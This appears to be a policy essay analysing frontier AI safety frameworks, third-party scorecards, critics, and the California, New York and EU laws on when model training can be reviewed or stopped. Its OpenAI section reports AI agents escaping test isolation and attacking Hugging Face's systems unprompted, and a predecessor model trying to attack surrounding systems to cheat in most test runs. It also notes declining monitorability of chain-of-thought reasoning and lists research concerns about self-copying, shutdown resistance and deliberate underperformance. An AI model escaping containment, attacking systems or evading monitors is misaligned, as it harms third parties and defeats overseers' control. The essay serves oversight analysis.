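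Meta's framework treats radiological and nuclear weapons as subjects for further study because the hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a chatbot can't supply. This reasoning is good for nuclear weapons but weaker for radiological ones, since someone who wants to spread contamination could use a stolen medical or industrial source. Meta is also studying machines that an AI could direct to injure people, such as drone swarms, and gives a sample threat scenario for them.

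Microsoft leaves out risks that depend heavily on how people use a model and on local laws and norms, and handles them in its general AI governance programme. It also leaves the more speculative long-term capabilities to researchers. Google includes manipulation but argues against very costly security for it, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

This division of labour is mostly sensible. A team that tests models for knowledge of nerve agents has no special insight into employment, and a framework that covered everything would probably cover nothing well. But a company's other programmes mostly review its own models and products and their uses. It is hard to see who at any of these companies would weigh a harm caused by all their models together, such as the loss of a profession. To apply the test for non-decisions, an analyst would have to find out whether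 anybody had asked the companies to weigh such harms.

The lists change. Meta added loss of control in 2026, and Microsoft added both loss of control and manipulation in an update that it links to new laws in the EU, California and New York. xAI takes its four categories from the EU's code. Google, Meta and Microsoft promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, and xAI promises to do so periodically. Meta also holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes. Of the five questions, outsiders have most visibly reopened the question of which harms count, though only for harms sudden or severe enough to qualify.

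### How much risk, compared with what

When the companies give figures, they are mostly for test scores, which are hard to convert into levels of risk. Meta says, as an example of what it would accept, that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the questions in a test on biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of getting round its safeguards. A model could therefore meet the standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60 per cent of the questions under attack. Meta may demand more of a more capable model. Whether 60 per cent is tolerable depends on how much those answers would help a real attacker, which the percentage does not measure.

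The companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. Microsoft considers how much help a model gives beyond what people can already get, including from models whose weights anyone can download. Under this marginal standard, Microsoft can more easily justify releasing a dangerous model if a careless developer has already published one.

Meta used to have a similar baseline. In 2025 it counted an outcome as new if people could not achieve it with "existing tools and resources". In 2026 it added "without access to general-purpose AI", so a harm can still count as new even if a rival's model already makes it possible. This improvement got far less attention than the change of labels. Meta has not applied it consistently, because in its experiments measuring how much a model helps people, the comparison group may use existing AI models.

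Google uses both baselines. It defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world that has no generative AI, so competitors' actions don't change them. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers whether similar models are already public and how well their developers protect them. A competitor's recklessness can therefore affect whether Google may release a model that reaches a threshold.

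Google's reasoning about rivals resembles Anthropic's. It writes that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. For a model that could replace any team of its AI researchers at similar cost, it recommends security close to the highest level that RAND describes, but says that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take this on. If rivals go ahead with releases, Google may follow them some of the way. It has not said what it would do if it built the most powerful models it expects and the rest of the field had not adopted that level of security.

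### What the scorecards reward

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who oversees the process. The paper scores every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and gives quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each.

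Anthropic came top with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company copying the best performer on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The typical company could therefore gain 36 points by matching what competitors have already promised, but no company has fully promised what the remaining 46 points require. The gap is widest for oversight, where the typical company scores 20 per cent and one copying the best performers would score 75. This is perhaps because companies can adopt committees and audits from other industries but have to invent much of the science of measuring AI risk.

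These grades are for documents, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more or less than it writes. They also note that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The grades predate the 2026 frameworks.

Several of their findings bear on the five questions. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, since words like "severe" and "acceptable" have no measurable meaning. Most scored close to zero for looking for risks nobody has thought of yet. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could lower standards together.

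The standard that Stelling and colleagues grade against gives a company some credit for having a procedure under which it could refuse a training run. A company should commit to pausing "development or deployment" if it cannot make its safeguards strong enough, though the "or" means that it could meet this standard by pausing deployment alone. Their standard for risk tolerance goes further. Companies should state the greatest risk they will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. A company that had done this could, in principle, estimate the risk of a planned model and reject it before spending anything on it. But the standard does not require anyone to compare building the model with not building it.

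A total score can also hide the loss of a promise to stop. The 2026 version of Meta's framework replaced "Stop development", but it also named the responsible executives, promised to protect staff who report breaches, and set out what Meta would publish about each model. Graders who add up points for all of these could easily give it a higher score than the 2025 version. It might deserve that score, but a reader who cares mainly about whether Meta would ever stop would need to check that commitment separately. Stelling and colleagues did examine how frameworks had changed over time, and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

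In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven broad criteria, each graded from A to F, but they did not grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues built on it, but thought that criteria as general as "robustness" gave companies too little guidance on what to change. The Future of Life Institute publishes a wider assessment, the AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues describe as having 33 indicators in six areas, many of them about what companies do outside their frameworks. The institute also organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, so it has publicly asked the companies it grades to stop.

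### Critics who reject the premises

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are much more pessimistic in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They think disaster is the most likely result of anyone building superintelligence. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, but speak only for themselves. They reviewed the early 2025 versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the companies have since replaced all five.

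They mainly object that the companies list particular dangers and guard against each one, when they ought to estimate the total risk and halt if it exceeds the expected benefits. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. They think most companies attempt the first, a few the second, and hardly any the third.

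In 2025, for example, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive AI but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify leaving out a risk by showing that it is small, but that not understanding a risk is no evidence that it is small. The same objection applies to Meta's first test, since a danger that Meta cannot yet simulate fails it. Meta would answer that it cannot test for something it cannot describe, and it does publish a list of such dangers for further work.

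They also point out that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring the ability out, or the model may have hidden it. To make the point, they add the missing qualifications to the companies' own sentences, so that a model "reaching" a threshold becomes a model that the company has *assessed as* reaching it. They also note that Anthropic had safety standards for deployment and security but none for training, which they think can itself be dangerous. Google's current rules for further development are open to the same criticism.

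The companies have, in effect, given some support to Collman and colleagues' demand for numbers. Anthropic now publishes a judgement about whether its benefits exceed its risks, and xAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm, though its framework gives no figures. Collman and colleagues accept that any figures would be guesses and that people would dispute them, and they consider that dispute the purpose of publishing them. There is a precedent at NASA. After the Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 and its engineers at about 1 in 100. At least one group was badly wrong, but the figures made the disagreement obvious. The comparison is weaker for superintelligent systems because they have no record on which to base an estimate, whereas the engineers could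 use the record of earlier rockets.

Collman and colleagues, like the graders at SaferAI, compare AI companies with mature industries and want an explicit limit on risk and a commitment to stop. The two groups draw different conclusions from the companies' poor showing. Stelling and colleagues write that low scores may be natural in such a young field and tell each company how to improve. Collman and colleagues see the field's youth as a reason not to build these systems yet. They might still consider a company with a perfect SaferAI score reckless if nobody knows how to control what it is building.

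A grader could reply that a scorecard has to judge a framework by its purpose, which is to manage the risks of models a company intends to build, just as a hospital hygiene inspector does not judge whether the hospital should perform surgery. The grader could add that if every company failed for trying to build advanced AI, Anthropic and Cohere would get the same mark and neither would learn anything from it. People who think building advanced AI is a mistake can argue for that elsewhere, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

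The reply answers the demand that graders decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Graders still have to look closely at refusals to train, because the companies that signed at Seoul made refusing one of the purposes of their frameworks. A grader can hold them to that without sharing Collman and colleagues' fears, by asking each company which test result would end a training run, who would give the order, and how outsiders would find out. Microsoft partly answers the first question but not the second.

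## OpenAI's framework and the point at which oversight begins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to act on its promise to stop development. Its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems. A few weeks later, its staff could not rule out that its next model had reached the highest danger level in its framework. OpenAI paused some training, and by November it had described safeguards for stages of development that the framework barely covers. It has still published very little about who decides to start building a model.

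### The Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) appears to be the newest. OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, but states there that it will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks only dangers that meet five criteria, which are much like Meta's four tests and partly based on them. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI, so a harm can count as new even if a rival's model already makes it possible, as it can under Meta's current framework.

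Three kinds of ability meet the criteria, and each has two thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in making known weapons | Helps an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or attacks such systems in new ways given only a general goal |
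| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Outperforms human researchers, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High in any of the three categories needs strong security while OpenAI develops it. If it reaches High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

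Requiring only that safeguards be specified is weak, because engineers can specify a safeguard long before it works. But OpenAI also requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which makes its overall promise about as strong as Microsoft's. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical need extra safeguards too, so in principle a forecast alone could oblige it to delay a training run.

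OpenAI lists five other abilities to research but sets no thresholds for them. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, deliberately do badly on tests, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying that the harm does not meet its definition of severe and that many of the remedies are up to society at large.

The first version, from December 2023, had a fixed schedule for testing during training. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary from that time, OpenAI was to run dangerous-capability tests at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. Version 2 has no such schedule. OpenAI tests models that it plans to release and some that it uses only internally. It will test a model earlier, at a point it chooses during development, only if its forecasts suggest that the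 model could pose a severe risk before release.

### Who can refuse

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones or different conditions for release. The listed options do not include recommending that OpenAI abandon the model. OpenAI expects the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

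The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Only the chief executive and the board can therefore say no, and the directors have to notice a problem and step in. Employees can report breaches and ask for a summary of the test results, which would help an engineer with doubts make her case.

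OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a developer without such safeguards raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own caution can achieve.

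The public announcement is an improvement on an exception in a footnote. But OpenAI could meet the requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's with very few safeguards if the rival has almost none. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't require itself to announce this. A competitor's release could therefore make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI using the clause.

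### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced some of their safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and also, without being told to, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

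OpenAI's promise in the framework to halt did not apply, because the company had not rated any model as Critical. The incident also exposed a gap in the idea behind if-then commitments, because the test itself caused the harm. A company that waits for test results before properly containing a model assumes that testing is safe.

OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then restarted them case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff did smaller runs to see how the models behaved.

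These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and show that a leading company can interrupt training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's executives had discretion over when to pause, how long for and which work to exempt, and the company published no test that the models had to pass before the large run could go ahead. It did accept that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

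### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, between the incident and that post, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra unless the work met stricter security requirements.

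It is hard to say whether this kept the promise to halt. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and it could argue that the stricter requirements were the safeguards the framework calls for. But in version 2 it had listed security practices only for High models and written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising an update, so outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare the new requirements with.

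Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Axios also reported that OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, so the company had announced the outcome of its review before finishing it. The date and conditions of the release remained uncertain.

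OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, making it the first model at that level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The post also concludes that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore believed it had already met the rating's conditions by the time the rating took effect.

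Some of the evidence for that conclusion is good. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also built a test, based on the July incident, in which a model given a very hard task could cheat by attacking the systems around it. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

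But OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies its release, disclosed a substantial decline in how well people can monitor that reasoning. A model that never cheats in a test is less reassuring if its reasoning has also become harder to monitor.

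OpenAI had restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. It had first described its largest run as "planned", so it may have delayed starting that run as well as continuing others. This was the closest OpenAI came that summer to reopening the question of whether to train a system. The delay ended once the new safety and security requirements were in place, and OpenAI did not report considering whether to cancel the run.

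### Safety documentation before training continues

A month after the restart, OpenAI proposed a more formal review in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, which calls for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour nobody has studied.

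Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team writes the safety case, and a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The board's safety committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.

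This is much stronger than the advisory group's role in the Preparedness Framework, because the group can only recommend, while here one unconvinced scientist can stop a run that everyone else wants. The dissenting report also addresses a problem Bachrach and Baratz would have recognized, because it makes someone responsible for raising objections that a junior engineer might keep to herself. However, the reviewers are all OpenAI executives, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to codify them. Because the veto is in guidelines rather than the company's bylaws, it is easier to withdraw.

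Researchers disagree about what a safety case should cover. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted design and training as development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to *deploy* in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines fall between the two. They apply before deployment but after pretraining, because reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model. Bu writes that the documentation must be ready before a team starts or continues a reinforcement learning run, while OpenAI's opening sentence mentions only continuing. Even on Bu's reading, the company has built and paid for the pretrained model before anyone can use the veto.

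OpenAI's next two posts were about containment. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained that OpenAI had resumed frontier training with stronger isolation. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models offline and stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

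The 35 seconds does not include the time it takes to decide. Under the August procedure, staff had up to 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. Still, fast shutdown and offline training directly address what went wrong in July and make building a model less dangerous.

Containment measures don't help anyone decide whether to build a model. A better sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model runs, should partly reassure people who fear that it will escape during training. It gives no reassurance to people who fear what governments or criminals will do with the finished model, or who think a private company should not decide whether to build it. Good containment may even weaken the case for a review before training, because executives can reply that nothing bad will happen while they find out what the model can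 do.

### Does late evidence justify a late decision?

The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Even tests of finished models miss some failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways its pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. A committee reviewing a plan for the model would have had little chance of foreseeing failures that testers of the finished model missed.

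A calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion of benefits and its expected harm is $7 billion. Pretraining costs $3 billion and reinforcement learning another $2 billion. The harm occurs only if the model is finished. Tests after pretraining may show that the harm would be either $1 billion or $13 billion, with equal probability.

| Decision | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Net benefit |
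|---|---|---|
| Start, and finish whatever happens | 10 − 7 − 3 − 2 | −2 |
| Continue after pretraining, if the tests reveal nothing new | 10 − 7 − 2 | +1 |
| Start, and finish only if the tests show low harm | ½ × (10 − 1 − 2) − 3 | +0.5 |

The last row is the case for OpenAI's approach. The company should start because the evidence it gets by spending the first $3 billion is worth more than it costs. This holds only if the company would stop after bad test results. Otherwise the first row applies, and it should not start.

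The second row shows why a review of whether to continue a project cannot replace a review of whether to start it. An honest reviewer under no pressure should reject the project at the start if she expects the tests to reveal nothing. If she first sees it after pretraining, she should approve it on the same evidence, because the $3 billion has already been spent.

The calculation also assumes that starting is harmless, which is difficult to believe after July. If pretraining and testing carried an expected harm of just $1 billion, the last row would fall to −0.5, and the company should not start even if it were fully prepared to stop. Containment can reduce the expected harm, so OpenAI has good reason to invest in it.

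Companies can extrapolate from smaller models to a planned model's general ability, so a reviewer could have some idea of it before training. Particular abilities are harder to predict. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models might have missed it. The example also supports frequent checks during training, which OpenAI promised in 2023 but left out of version 2 of the framework.

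The models before Astra also showed a clear trend toward greater cyber risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and each later launch needed stronger cyber safeguards. Nobody could have known from this that Astra would reach Critical by August, but under OpenAI's own rules, a forecast was enough to require the Critical safeguards. A reviewer could reasonably have thought Critical likely enough to ask for those safeguards before the large reinforcement learning runs.

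Forecasts of how a model will *behave* look much less reliable. Sol attacked surrounding systems in more than half of OpenAI's test runs, but Astra, its more capable successor, never tried to. Someone who had seen only Sol's results might have expected Astra to do the same or worse. Review before training would therefore be more useful for deciding what safeguards a model needs than for predicting whether the model will try to evade them. This uncertainty isn't a reason to go ahead by default, because bad surprises are as hard to foresee as good ones.

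The information for such a review would not be hard to collect. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that before a training run, companies could share how much computation they plan to use, how capable they expect the model to be, whether it will approach a risk threshold, and how they will monitor it during training. OpenAI could give the same details to the executives who can already veto reinforcement learning, and ask for a dissenting report on the plan. At the end of November, it took a partial step towards this for the whole industry by proposing that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

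### The five questions at OpenAI

| Question | Class | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Should this system be trained at all? | Open once training is under way; assumed before pretraining | Critical abilities can halt development, and under the September guidelines a reviewer can veto a reinforcement learning run |
| Who decides? | Assumed | OpenAI's executives decide and its board can reverse them, with no argument for leaving the choice to the company |
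| Which harms count? | Open | OpenAI reviews its list against five published criteria, and has added and removed harms |
| How much risk is tolerable? | Open | The chief executive accepts or rejects the remaining risk each time, with no stated limit |
| What follows if others go ahead? | Answered with reasons | OpenAI may lower its requirements on published conditions, because a careless rival raises the risk for everyone |

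The first row is the hardest to classify. OpenAI has delayed training, and has given more people the power to stop it than its framework did. The assumption that pretraining will go ahead meets some of the conditions for a non-decision: OpenAI chooses whether to begin each model, people have publicly asked it not to, and rules for continuing a run make sense only if somebody has started one. The scope of the September review could also be keeping out the question of whether to begin. But OpenAI's board or executives may discuss each new model before they pay for it, and they had a respectable reason to put the formal review where they did, because the evidence arrives late. An investigator would need something like an employee's request to review a planned model, and the reply she received, to show that anyone had kept the question off the agenda.

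## Laws that require companies to write and follow a framework

The largest developers can no longer choose whether to have a framework, though OpenAI can still withdraw its September guidelines because no law required it to write them. California has required a framework since January 2026 under SB 53, and New York will require one from January 2027 under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and most leading developers have agreed to do this through a code of practice that includes a framework. In all three places the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and no official has a clear power to forbid a training run.

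### California

SB 53 applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that size. The company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally.

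The company chooses its own thresholds. Legislators set no limit on risk and did not require a company to promise that it would ever stop. The only decisions a framework must cover are whether to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and a company normally makes both after most of the training is over. A framework that doesn't address whether to train a model would therefore comply.

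Legislators settled which harms count. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Mass unemployment doesn't meet this definition, or Meta's. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to do the same for the list of harms.

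The definition is stricter than many company frameworks in one respect. It excludes dangerous information only if people can already get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't argue that a risk falls outside the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. It can still cite the rival's chatbot under its own framework when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

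Officials learn about a company's internal models mainly from the company itself. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The public sees neither the summaries nor the incident reports, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. One sensible reason for the exemption is that a description of how a model evades its monitors could help an attacker.

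California's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it misleads the public about its risks or fails to comply with its own framework. This makes the company's published promises enforceable, unlike those in voluntary frameworks. Each fine is small, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements, though a company might fear the lawsuit more than the fine.

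A company can also avoid the problem by promising less. SB 53 allows it to change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the law did not prevent what Anthropic did in February. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI has one too. Companies may keep two documents simply for convenience, but doing so lets them put their more ambitious promises in the one that prosecutors are less likely to enforce.

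SB 53 gives staff more than it gives the public. An employee whose job is to manage these risks can tell the attorney general if she reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and the company may not punish her for it. She does not have to show that anyone broke the framework. An engineer with doubts about a training run could therefore report them to a public official, and her report would be the kind of evidence that someone investigating non-decisions needs. The attorney general could pass it to the legislature or the governor, but SB 53 gives none of them the power to halt the run.

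### New York

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have decided what was unreasonable. This ban was one of the provisions that set the bill apart from the other transparency bills the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace its text, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement dropped the ban before it had applied to anyone.

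Most of the replacement, which the New York State Senate publishes, follows SB 53 closely, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it approaches them. In New York, the company has 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for reporting on internal use. The maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation.

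One clause does apply before training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, with nothing about the model, so the requirement resembles a licence to train only in form. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which would be trivial next to the cost of a large training run.

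The clause may matter more later, because New York created an office to administer the law. The office can make rules and charges developers for its costs. From 2028 it will report to the governor and legislature every year with any changes it recommends, which gives New York an official procedure for reconsidering the whole law, including the questions legislators left to companies. By November the office had opened registration and the attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both states' laws may conflict with an order from President Trump directing federal agencies to challenge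 burdensome state AI rules.

### The European Union

The EU's rules start at a lower level of training computation, 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate a model's training computation before the main pretraining run, so it may be notified before the model is trained.

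The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

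A signatory writes a framework covering at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other dangers, including threats to fundamental rights and to society. For each danger, it defines levels of risk and explains which it would accept and why. It sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and later a report on each model it puts on the market. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find anyone qualified.

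Signatories also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The promise covers training, so on paper it leaves open whether to continue with a model. The company decides, but must justify its decision to a regulator who can disagree. Neither American state gives its officials that role.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (including before release), restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. The Act includes no express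 power to stop a training run.

Enforcement also depends on staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people as the powers took effect. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but a team of that size would still struggle to check several large companies' risk judgements in depth, and will probably have to rely on much of what the companies submit.

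### One dangerous model under three laws

Suppose a company has offices in California and New York, sells several models in Europe, and is training a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Tests show that the model can break into well-protected networks without human help. The company's framework requires it to put safeguards against this in place only before releasing a model. The company decides not to release the model, finishes training it, and lets its engineers use it to write code.

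In California, the company has to assess the risk from internal use of its models and send the state a summary. If its staff honestly report that the risk is severe and that the company is continuing, it has met this duty. It doesn't owe the public a report on the model, because it hasn't deployed it. A worried employee can go to the attorney general, but even an attorney general who agrees with her can sue only over a broken rule, and the company has followed its framework.

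New York officials would be in much the same position from January 2027. They could ask for reports on a tighter schedule and perhaps write rules requiring more information, but they could not order the company to delete the model or stop using it.

In Europe, a company's duties for a model it hasn't released depend on what it plans to do with the model. If it intends to sell the model there eventually, it should already have notified the Commission. If it signed the code, it must be able to explain why it considered the risk acceptable enough to continue, and saying that its framework covers only releases would be a poor explanation. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start) also leaves out models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect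 people's rights. If the company never means to sell the model, it has a good argument that the Act does not apply. The Commission might reply that a model that writes the code for the company's products is essential to them, and no court has ruled on this.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company write? | A public framework, reports on released models and summaries of internal risk | The same in more detail, plus a registration statement | Under the code, a framework and a report on each model it sells |
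| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The company | The company | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| What can a regulator check? | Reports, and whether the company follows its framework | The same, plus information it requires by rule | Documents and the model itself |
| When does the duty begin? | At the start of a large run, though most reports come later | Before development for registration, otherwise as in California | When the developer learns that a model will cross the threshold, subject to the research exemption |
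| Can anyone forbid a training run? | No | No, though an unregistered company faces fines | No express power |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a company's internal models, which improves on frameworks that apply only to release. But both laws give officials information without any means of acting on it. The EU has strong powers, though they may not apply until a company wants to sell its model.

### The first European inquiries

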